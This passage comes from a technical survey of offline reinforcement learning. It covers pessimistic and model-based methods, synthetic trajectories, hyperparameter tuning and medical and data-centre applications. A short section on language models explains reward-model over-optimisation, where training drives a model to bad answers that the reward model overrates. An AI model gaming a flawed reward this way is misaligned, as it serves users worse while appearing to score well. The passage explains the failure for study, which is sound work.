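Some methods keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. Each transition then also records a cost, which might be 1 whenever an HIV patient's healthy T-cells are below a minimum and 0 otherwise. The task is to find

$$\max_h J_r(h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(h)\le\kappa,$$

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost and κ the limit. A common approach is to maximise J_r − λ(J_c − κ) and to raise the weight λ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

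Extrapolation error also affects estimated costs, but here the danger is underestimation rather than overestimation. A treatment with few records may look harmless because its cost estimate is too low, so a cautious method needs to estimate costs high and rewards low. Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) does this. Another method, the constrained decision transformer, takes the cost limit as an input, so users can change it after training. Even a correct limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. If the limit κ is 1, a policy may cause 100 violations in one run out of 100 and none in the others.

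Li and colleagues compared specialised methods with a much simpler one on a benchmark called SafetyGymnasium. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero and trained ATAC on what was left, without telling it anything about costs. These are their results for the eight tasks with the simplest robot. The benchmark divides each cost by the limit, so a value above 1 breaks it:

| Task | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | Best specialised reward | Best specialised cost |
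|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| Button 2 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| Circle 1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Circle 2 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Goal 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Goal 2 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Push 1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Push 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

ATAC kept within the limit on five tasks and the best specialised method on four, even though the comparison used whichever specialised method had done best on each task. But when ATAC exceeded the limit, it did so by a wide margin, reaching more than four times the limit on one task. It also usually collected less reward. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. For a hospital, it is more worrying that even the best specialised method broke its limit on half of these tasks.

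### Language models and fixed preference data

Developers often train language models on a fixed set of comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers. A reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the language model then learns to give answers with high scores. Since the comparisons cover only a tiny part of all possible answers, some bad answers get high scores by mistake, and training can raise the scores while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty, with weight β, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. With this penalty, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 10β compared with all the others. The trained model will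 then give it about 69% of the time. With the CQL penalty at the same weight, the probability would rise only about sixfold, to 0.06%, because that penalty grows much faster as a rare answer becomes more likely. Neither penalty depends on whether anyone compared the answer with another. Li and colleagues suggest that pessimism might allow a model to learn to avoid hateful speech without anyone first collecting examples of it, but their experiments did not include language models.

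## Generating synthetic trajectories with a learned model

CQL and IQL train a policy directly on the recorded transitions. A model-based method first trains a neural network to predict the reward and the next state for any state and action. It then uses this model as a simulator that can generate as many new transitions as training requires, including some for actions that do not appear in the recorded data.

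Every reward and next state in an artificial trajectory is real. In a deterministic system, the only errors come from the jumps between records, which an analyst can measure. A trajectory from a learned model has no jumps, but its errors are harder to see. They can also grow, because each prediction starts from the state that the last one produced. If every step adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the predicted state is off by about 0.16 after ten steps and by 11.6 after fifty.

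A planner favours plans whose returns the model overestimates, just as fitted Q iteration favours actions whose values are overestimated. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots in a learned model without any protection against this. The policies often did as well as those from earlier offline methods such as BCQ. But on three of the robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, because further training mostly exploited the model's errors.

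### A penalty for model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(x,u) = r(x,u) - \lambda\, e(x,u),$$

where e(x, u) is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy in the model with these lower rewards.

The method has a guarantee if e is never too small. Suppose e(x, u) is at least the sum over all next states of the difference between the predicted and the true probability. No state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ) or less than minus that amount, so a wrong prediction changes the expected value of the next state by at most e · r_max/(1 − γ). With λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), the penalty covers this error at every step. Every policy's return in the penalised model is then a lower bound on its real return, and the computed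 policy ĥ satisfies

$$J(\hat h) \;\ge\; \max_h\big[J(h) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon(h)\big],$$

where ε(h) is the expected discounted sum of e along the path of policy h in the model. The model should be fairly accurate along the path of the behaviour policy, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

The λ in the theorem is very large, reaching 99 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99. If the model assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states, e is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all of the highest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune.

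They also replace e with a quantity that has no guarantee. MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state, and uses the largest predicted standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the measure in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between the networks, which is a different quantity. A drug that helps half of all patients has a large predicted spread even with a million records. A network can also predict a small spread in a region without data if outcomes in the surrounding records vary little. The real error depends on the unknown dynamics, so no method can compute it. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a learned distance instead.

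Yu and colleagues considered a version closer to CGRL, in which the penalty is the distance between the predicted and the true next state, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant of the value function. They preferred the version above because this constant generally cannot be verified from a fixed dataset.

MOPO had the highest score on six of the twelve D4RL datasets in its original tests. But on a dataset that mixed expert and weaker runs of the hopping robot, it scored 23.7 while plain imitation scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it. By the theorem, this failure could not happen if the error estimates were valid and small along the expert's path.

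### A stopping state outside the known region

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the analyst can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. Any unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which the system never leaves and where every step gives the lowest possible reward, −r_max. MOPO's penalty lets a policy cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is large enough, whereas MOReL sends the policy to HALT at the first unknown pair.

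Leaving aside errors in planning and in the distribution of starting states, the computed policy falls short of the best policy h* by at most

$$J(h^*) - J(\hat h) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],$$

where τ is the time at which h* first takes an unknown action in the real system. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. If h* first takes an unknown action after 100 steps, the second term is about 73, and if it does so after 500 steps, it is about 1.3. The first term is 39,600α, so even an error of 0.001 allows a loss of about 40.

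No offline method can avoid the second kind of loss in every system. Kidambi and colleagues construct cases where the best policy sometimes takes actions the data does not record, and any policy computed from that data loses nearly as much as their upper bound allows.

In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. This measures missing data more directly than MOPO's predicted spread, but all four networks can make similar wrong predictions, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to this version. In the experiments, the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return.

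MOReL averaged 64.4 on the twelve D4RL datasets, against 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. These scores are now out of date. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses newer versions of the datasets and lists MOPO at 70.3 and the best method at 83.6.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a stopping state. It ends simulated runs outside a known region, but the reward afterwards is zero instead of a large negative number. This is cautious only if continuing would usually earn more than zero. In a task where every step has a negative reward, a policy could get a higher return by entering the unknown region to end the run.

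### Nearest neighbours with a charge for distance

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, returned to recorded transitions. Their method estimates the value of an action from the k nearest records N(x, u) of the same action, and subtracts a charge C for each unit of distance:

$$\tilde Q(x,u)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N(x,u)}\Big[r^i+\gamma\max_{u'}\tilde Q(y^i,u')-C\,\|x-x^i\|\Big].$$

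Every step leads to a state y^i from the file, so the decision problem is finite, with no more states than records, and a computer can solve it exactly. One program handled a million states in less than 30 seconds.

CGRL also plans over recorded transitions and charges for distance, but it derives the charge from the Lipschitz constants and the number of steps left. Shrestha and colleagues instead suggest setting C to the order of magnitude of the observed rewards. In the four-record example, where the rewards are 1 and 3, this rule doesn't settle the plan. With k = 1 and no discounting, the two-step totals are:

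| Sequence | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| AB | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| BA | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.8 | −7.7 |
| BB | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The planner picks BB with C = 1, AB with C = 2 and AA with C = 3. All these totals are guaranteed to be lower bounds only if C is at least 2, the value of L_Q(2). For an infinite horizon with discounting, the corresponding value of C is L_ρ/(1 − γL_f), which exists only if γL_f is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, it is 100 times L_ρ.

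Shrestha and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, which also covers random systems. It limits the loss relative to the best policy to

$$\frac{2\big(L\,\bar d_{\max}+Q_{\max}\,\epsilon\big)}{1-\gamma},$$

where L is a Lipschitz constant for values, d̄_max the largest average distance to the k nearest records, Q_max the highest value in the finite problem, and ϵ an allowance for chance. The first part charges for the worst hole anywhere in the data, which CGRL avoids. The second part is also large. With four measurements, 100,000 records, k = 5, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of about 400 times Q_max, if one ignores the constants in the formula.

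Some penalty is necessary in practice. On a cart-pole balancing task with 100,000 transitions, policies trained without one (C = 0) were extremely poor on all three datasets. A very large C worked on data from a skilled policy but failed on mixed and random data, because it kept the policy close to bad actions. Between these extremes, the value of C made little difference to the results.

For images, the method measures distance between the internal features of a trained network. On eight Atari games, it usually did better than the network that supplied the features. But Shrestha and colleagues chose the best of six settings by playing the real games. With one setting fixed in advance, the version built on BCQ's features was significantly worse than BCQ on three games.

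When the decision problem is explicit, an analyst can also add caution without retraining. In a simulated room, a robot could take a short path between cones, with a reward of −10 for hitting one, or a longer path around an obstacle. Shrestha and colleagues solved the problem again with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. The new policy took the longer path and averaged 0.72, compared with 0.42 for the original.

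### Stitching recorded runs together

*BATS* (Char, Mehta et al., 2022) uses a learned model only to make short connections between recorded states. It searches for a few actions that the model predicts will lead from one recorded state to a point close to another. It adds this connection to the recorded transitions, with a penalty for the remaining distance, and solves the resulting finite problem. A neural network then learns to imitate the best trajectories, so the policy also covers states outside the dataset.

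On a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the data was mostly random actions, with five expert runs. Imitating the stitched trajectories solved the task, but imitating all the data did not. Char and colleagues then replayed the actions from one stitched trajectory. The real car followed the planned path closely, but when the learned model predicted the whole path by itself, its predictions became badly wrong before step 100.

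For deterministic systems, the method gives both lower and upper bounds on a policy's value. It uses a bisimulation distance, under which two states that are ε apart have values that differ by at most ε for a given policy, so it does not need L_f or L_ρ. If a connection misses its target by less than ε_j, subtracting γε_j from its reward gives a lower bound on the policy's value, and adding γε_j gives an upper bound.

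But that distance has to be learned from the same limited data, and it depends on the policy, which depends on the penalties. A learned distance gave quite accurate values for the car. Char and colleagues couldn't get one to work on their other tasks, so they used ordinary distance multiplied by a tuned constant. The results on those tasks therefore have no guarantee, whereas CGRL's bound holds for any data if its two constants are right.

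Stitching achieved the highest returns on two of three mazes, with 141.8 and 133.6 against 88.2 and 74.8 for the best alternatives. On the largest maze it reached 107.7, while a model-based method related to CQL reached 150.3. The data came from a controller that wandered through the mazes at random. Most policies that stayed close to these data reached the goal and then left it, as the controller had.

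### What generated data can add

Other researchers train a generative model on the records and add its output to the dataset. They usually use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic example by removing the noise in small steps. It can produce a whole sequence of states, actions and rewards at once, which avoids predicting each time step from the last. Goli and colleagues' STITCH-OPE uses such a model for off-policy evaluation.

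Synthetic trajectories, however realistic, contain no evidence about the system beyond the original records and the assumptions built into the network. If a complication is missing from the records, a model trained on them can't be expected to generate it at the right rate, and generating more synthetic patients won't correct this.

Counting synthetic records as real can therefore undo the caution in other methods. In the earlier two-drug example, suppose an analyst adds 990 synthetic records to the ten real ones for drug B, with the same recovery rate as the real ones. The drug's worst-case return rises from 33.2 to 75.3, and the robust plan switches from drug A to drug B even though no more patients have taken drug B. Synthetic records would also raise the counts of rare actions above SPIBB's threshold and reduce the measured sample dispersion. Any count or coverage check has to use the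 original records.

Generated data can still help a policy learn. A network trained on only a few records may fit their noise, and extra examples between those records smooth its estimates. Generated data can also give good runs more weight, but an analyst can do that without generating data, for example by training the policy to imitate only the best tenth of the runs. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) acknowledges that its method both resamples high-value transitions and adds new ones. If the resulting policy scores better than one that imitates the full dataset, the score doesn't show which of the two changes helped. Testing whether the new transitions help requires a comparison with a policy trained on only the real records, reweighted in the same way.

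Char and colleagues' replay is a more direct test, since it checks whether the generated path can happen. Another test is to set a task that no recorded run performs well. Yu and colleagues took data from a half-cheetah robot learning to run and changed the rewards so that it also had to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards, MOPO scored 4,017, and the same algorithm without the penalty scored 2,971. Reweighting complete runs could hardly produce such a gain. But the running data contained evidence about how the robot's legs respond, which the model could use for the new task. In a second task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531, the best recorded run scored 2,312, and the algorithm without the penalty scored 14.

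### Is the pessimism about the right thing?

To keep errors from growing, MOPO and similar methods start each simulated run from a recorded state and stop it after a few steps. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, because runs stop early, some states can be reached only on the last step. These states appear in the simulated data as next states y, but no transition starts from them. The training target r + γQ̂(y, h(y)) uses their values, which training never corrects. This is the same failure as with the untried action in the two-state example, except that here the policy can't try any action from such a state.

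To find out how much this matters, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes. If model error had been the main problem, performance should have improved. The table gives scores for MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
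|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

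A perfect model made the score collapse on five of the nine datasets. Wrong rewards can't explain why value estimates explode in the standard procedure. The rewards would have to be around 100 million to produce such estimates, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states solved the problem completely.

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for model uncertainty had worked largely by accident, since the model tends to be most uncertain far from the data, where the uncorrected states also lie. RAVL drops the penalty, trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target. This is still pessimism, but about values instead of dynamics. They note that models for these benchmarks are highly accurate. A model of patients would probably be much less accurate, and a method that used it would need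 to guard against errors in both the dynamics and the values.

Ni and colleagues question whether offline methods need deliberate pessimism at all. Instead of planning for the worst plausible model, a Bayesian method maximises the average return over all plausible models m, weighted by their probability given the data:

$$\max_h\;\mathbb E_{m\mid\text{data}}\big[J_m(h)\big].$$

The Bayesian policy bases its actions on what has happened since deployment, so it can adapt as evidence shows which model fits. Suppose a known drug cures half of all patients, and an untried drug's cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Giving 100 patients the known drug cures 50 on average. If the first ten get the new drug instead, and their results are enough to show which drug is better, giving the other 90 the better drug raises the average to about 61. If the new drug never works, testing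 it means five fewer cures on average. Ni and colleagues' experiment has the same structure, with two slot machines of which only one appears in the data, and a sufficiently pessimistic policy never tries the other.

Adapting this way means experimenting on the first patients. In the example, the only harm from a failed treatment is a missed cure. If the new drug could kill, averaging over the plausible models would deter the policy from using it only if those models gave that outcome enough weight. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, represents the plausible models with 100 networks trained on the same records, so all of them may miss a danger that the records don't contain.

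NEUBAY uses a single network for each simulated run and ends the run when its networks disagree more than they do on any recorded transition. Many runs last 64 to 512 steps. Long runs reduce overestimation because the uncorrected value at the end counts for less. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs earlier, at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded transitions exceed, the average score on D4RL's movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. NEUBAY therefore still relies on detecting where its model is unreliable and ends runs there but, unlike MOReL, it doesn't treat the outcome as bad.

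NEUBAY's 80.1 was slightly below the 83.6 of the best cautious method. The gap was much wider on mazes for a four-legged robot, where NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best cautious method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Hospital records probably have narrow coverage too, because doctors mostly follow the same guidelines. Adaptation seems to explain little of NEUBAY's success on the movement tasks, where a version without memory still averaged 75.8.

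Other researchers have extended the Bayesian approach to planning (*Reflect-then-Plan*, 2025) and to systems with several agents (*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, 2026).

Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score on the movement tasks, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues found this by testing the policies in the true environment, which is also how they chose two other settings for every dataset.

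## Choosing the degree of caution and testing before use

Every cautious method has a setting that the analyst must choose, but an analyst with a fixed dataset usually can't test policies in the true environment the way Ni and colleagues did. The analyst must choose the Lipschitz constants in CGRL, the threshold for rare actions in SPIBB, the penalty weight in MOPO, and the weight α in CQL.

The earlier example of four HIV treatments shows how much such a setting matters. The second drug alone had an estimated return of 90, based on eight records, and doctors chose it for 10% of patients. For four values of α, the policy with the highest return after CQL's penalty is:

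| α | Both drugs | First drug only | Second drug only | Neither drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 31% | 44% | 0% |
| 20 | 53% | 27% | 19% | 1% |
| 200 | 59% | 25% | 11% | 5% |

If α is 1.6 or less, every patient gets the drug with eight records. If α is 200, the policy is almost the same as what the doctors did. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the first failure over-generalisation and the second non-generalisation. The records aren't enough to identify the best row, because that depends on the true return of a treatment that hardly anyone received.

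Researchers usually choose the degree of caution by running the candidates in the simulator and keeping the best. In a hospital, this would mean experimenting on patients. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that much of this tuning goes undocumented. Many papers also use a different range of settings for each task, which in effect means proposing a new method each time.

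### Tuning from the records alone

The easiest substitute for a trial is the return that the trained Q-function predicts, but choosing α this way leads to too little caution. In the table, the average estimate under each policy is 90 for α = 1, 70 for α = 5, 60 for α = 20 and 55 for α = 200. An analyst who chose the α with the highest estimate would always pick the smallest value.

A better approach is to hold back some histories and use them for off-policy evaluation of each candidate policy. Paine and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 2,560 policies from three algorithms on ten tasks. According to Omi and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation could often rank the policies without further trials.

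*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) follows the same workflow for a program that keeps buses evenly spaced by deciding how long to hold them at stops. It compares each policy's actual return with the average value from its critic, the network that estimates the Q-function. The policies that had learned almost nothing useful had low critic values and very low returns, so the critic could have been used to screen them out. Ranking the remaining policies is harder, and this screening does not measure the risk of rare accidents.

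*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that off-policy evaluation has its own settings, which researchers also tune with online trials. The paper proposes TOReL, which chooses settings from the dataset alone. In tests on simulated robots, a tuning procedure that used online trials needed many of them to match TOReL's choice, and on a walking robot it never matched it within the number of trials tested.

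None of this adds evidence about the second drug, which has eight records in the file. If an analyst holds back half the file for checking, about four of those records remain for training.

### Counting the trials

Jackson and colleagues propose that, when a system can tolerate a few bad runs, researchers state how many trials they allow and report performance for that number. For each method, their procedure fixes one range of settings for all datasets, trains 20 policies with settings drawn at random from that range, and gives eight of those policies to a bandit algorithm. In each episode, the bandit runs one policy, favouring those that have scored well or have had few runs. After each episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the whole simulation 500 times.

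None of the ten algorithms did consistently well across the nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside the tasks with running and walking robots, the three model-based methods, which included MOPO and MOReL, never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain imitation. Their inventors had developed them on those robot tasks, and earlier versions had also used the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, which a real analyst may not have.

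More trials sometimes made the choice of policy worse. On one hopping-robot dataset, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractors, had a poor average return but a higher best run than the good policies. Suppose one policy scores 80 in every run, while seven distractors each score 100 in 30% of runs and 20 in the rest, an average of 44. With one run each, a given distractor scores higher than the good policy 30% of the time, but at least one of the seven does so 92% of the time. A short pilot that keeps whichever policy scored highest is therefore a poor test, especially when the main concern is an occasional bad run.

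*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same protocol for a robot in a maze. Its method succeeds 80% of the time after 35 evaluation episodes and 84% after 200. Running 35 episodes in a simulator takes few resources, but in a hospital it would mean treating 35 patients with untested policies.

Omi and colleagues used far larger budgets, testing the policy from every setting for 100 episodes. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, which is still 2,500 to 5,000 episodes. With published settings, BCQ was ahead of IQL on the 49 datasets compared, but after tuning IQL was ahead.

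The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs. For two algorithms, the most influential setting on continuous tasks controlled caution. In ReBRAC it was the weight that keeps the policy near the recorded actions, and in CQL it was a threshold on the conservative penalty.

Settings can also be chosen using other problems. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of runs on each training environment, pooled them, and used the median of each setting as a new default. They tested these defaults on 25 environments that they had not used to choose them. On their scale, where 1 is the average return of the recorded runs, the interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning on each environment reached 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials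 on the target environment.

This is the most encouraging result here for someone who has only a fixed dataset. But it is an average over simulated tasks, and a default that does well on average may not be cautious enough for the dataset they have.

### Environments absent from the data

A policy can also pass every test in the environment that produced its data and then fail in a slightly different one. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. For each game, an agent trained online produced a million transitions of skilled play on 200 levels. The researchers trained several offline methods on these data, chose settings on 50 other levels, and tested the policies on 100 more.

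Plain imitation beat BCQ, CQL and IQL by a wide margin on both the training levels and the new ones, and the online agent beat them all. Imitation also stayed ahead when half the data came from an agent that was only half as good, although reinforcement learning usually has an advantage over imitation on mixed data. As a check, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data. Offline reinforcement learning matched or beat imitation on most games in that test, so faulty code probably doesn't explain its weaker results elsewhere.

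Spreading a million transitions over 100,000 levels (ten per level) instead of 200 (5,000 per level) clearly improved performance on new levels. Collecting ten times as many transitions from the same 200 levels helped only slightly, and the performance gap between training levels and new levels stayed about the same. If this carries over to medicine, a few records from each of many hospitals would be more useful than long histories from one.

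The other test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a written description. With 452 human demonstrations as training data, imitation again scored higher than BCQ and CQL on new descriptions. Longer training raised every method's score on the training descriptions but lowered it on new ones, so an analyst who checked only the training descriptions would have trained for too long.

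The caution in BCQ and CQL applies to unrecorded actions in recorded states. On a new level, every state is unrecorded. The network then has to generalise from old states to new ones to judge which actions are well supported, and this is the same kind of generalisation that the caution was meant to guard against. I doubt this explains the whole result.

The offline reinforcement learning methods also did worse on the levels they had trained on, so part of the problem was learning from many levels at once. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) gives stronger evidence that unfamiliar states matter. It found that poor performance often came from states outside the training data, a problem most current algorithms do not explicitly address. Data with wide coverage helped even when the recorded behaviour was poor.

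### Sepsis and the missing column

The best-known medical case is about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues computed a treatment policy from intensive-care records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). Every four hours, the policy picks one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Off-policy evaluation estimated a higher return for the policy than for the doctors.

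Critics objected that very few patients had received the treatment the policy would have chosen. As in the earlier HIV example, importance sampling then gives almost every history a weight of zero. Evaluators can avoid this by treating the policy as slightly random, but then a handful of patients may dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

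where w_i is the importance weight of patient i. Suppose a file has 10,000 patients, of whom five have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 0.01. The effective sample size is about seven.

Another criticism was that some recommendations looked odd where there was little data. Suppose 400 very ill patients received a high dose and half of them died, while four similar patients received none and all survived, perhaps because they were already recovering. A policy chosen by average outcome would withhold the drug from very ill patients.

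Hidden confounding is harder to deal with. Take 1,000 patients whose records look the same. Half of them look well to the doctor and half look ill, but nobody writes this down. A drug lowers mortality from 10% to 8% in patients who look well and from 50% to 40% in those who look ill. Doctors give it to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second:

| | Looked well | Looked ill | Deaths | Recorded mortality |
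|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 100 | 400 | 8 + 160 | 33.6% |
| No drug | 400 | 100 | 40 + 50 | 18.0% |

The drug helps everyone, but in the records it appears to nearly double mortality, so a policy computed from them never gives it. The predicted mortality under this policy is 18%, but the true mortality would be 30%, compared with 25.8% under the doctors. Each choice has 500 records, so the data pass a coverage check, SPIBB has no rare action to avoid, and off-policy evaluation also gives 18%.

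A much weaker preference for treating patients who look ill is still enough to mislead. If doctors gave the drug to 58% of the patients who looked ill and 42% of those who looked well, the records would show no benefit from it.

Komorowski and colleagues excluded doses that doctors rarely gave to patients in a particular state, which partly addresses the problem of thin data. They presented the policy as advice for doctors that would need prospective testing, and only that testing deals with confounding.

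### When to start vasopressin

In 2025, the Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS) examined the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock, who usually get norepinephrine first. Doctors disagree about the timing. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the OVISS policy recommended adding vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 μg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for doctors. Guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.50. Because the policy covers a single decision about timing, on which practice already varies widely, an evaluator can find far more patients whose treatment matched it than for a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

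The estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier research would suggest. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, considers this a reason for caution. It cites pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). VASST, the largest early trial, found no difference in 28-day mortality among its 778 patients. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports that among VASST patients with less severe shock, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without (p = 0.05). This is weak support for starting vasopressin earlier, because the result is borderline and comes from a subgroup.

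A randomised trial can remove the confounding that OVISS can't rule out. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes VASSPR, which assigns whole hospitals to one of two strategies and later switches them. Doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. Care teams may depart from the threshold for individual patients, which would make any difference between the strategies look smaller.

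VASSPR compares early treatment with late treatment and doesn't test the OVISS policy itself. If early treatment works better, that will support the policy's general advice to treat early, but it won't show that the policy correctly identifies which patients need the drug and when.

### Cooling a data centre

Hidden confounding is less of a threat in many industrial systems, because the old controller is a program and its sensor readings are recorded in the data. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used such records to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. A room with 11 units has 22 controls, a fan speed and a water valve for each unit. The state has about 80 measurements. The data came from conventional controllers, so coverage was narrow.

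To generalise beyond it, Zhan and colleagues used a constraint based on time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics still hold if time runs backwards. They trained one network f to predict how the state changes under an action, and another, g, to predict the reverse change from the resulting state. Both work on a compressed description z of the state and v of the action. The two predictions should cancel, so the penalty is

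$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \big\|f(z,v)+g\big(z+f(z,v),\,v\big)\big\|^2.$$

If f predicts that an aisle will cool by 1 °C, g should predict that it will warm by 1 °C from the cooler state. If g predicts a warming of only 0.4 °C, the mismatch is 0.6 °C and the penalty is 0.36. A model of the room's layout, which links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, adds more physical knowledge.

The policy then maximises its estimated value minus two penalties, one for distance from the recorded action, as in TD3+BC, and one for ℓ_sym at the action it chooses. The symmetry penalty therefore also applies to unrecorded actions. It can detect predictions that contradict each other, but not a mistake that both networks share. For example, two networks that both predicted no change would incur no symmetry penalty, and only the data rule that out.

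In a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, the policy was much more efficient with the symmetry constraint than without it, in six-hour runs at both low and high load. Zhan and colleagues also compared their policy with other methods there, with a limit of 22 °C for the cold aisle. Their policy never broke the limit. CQL used little energy but did break it, so being cautious about unrecorded actions evidently doesn't guarantee a safe temperature.

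In the real data centre, the operator let the policy control four of the 11 cooling units at first, then six, then all 11. The experiments ran for over 2,000 hours in 2024. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14 to 21%, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limits.

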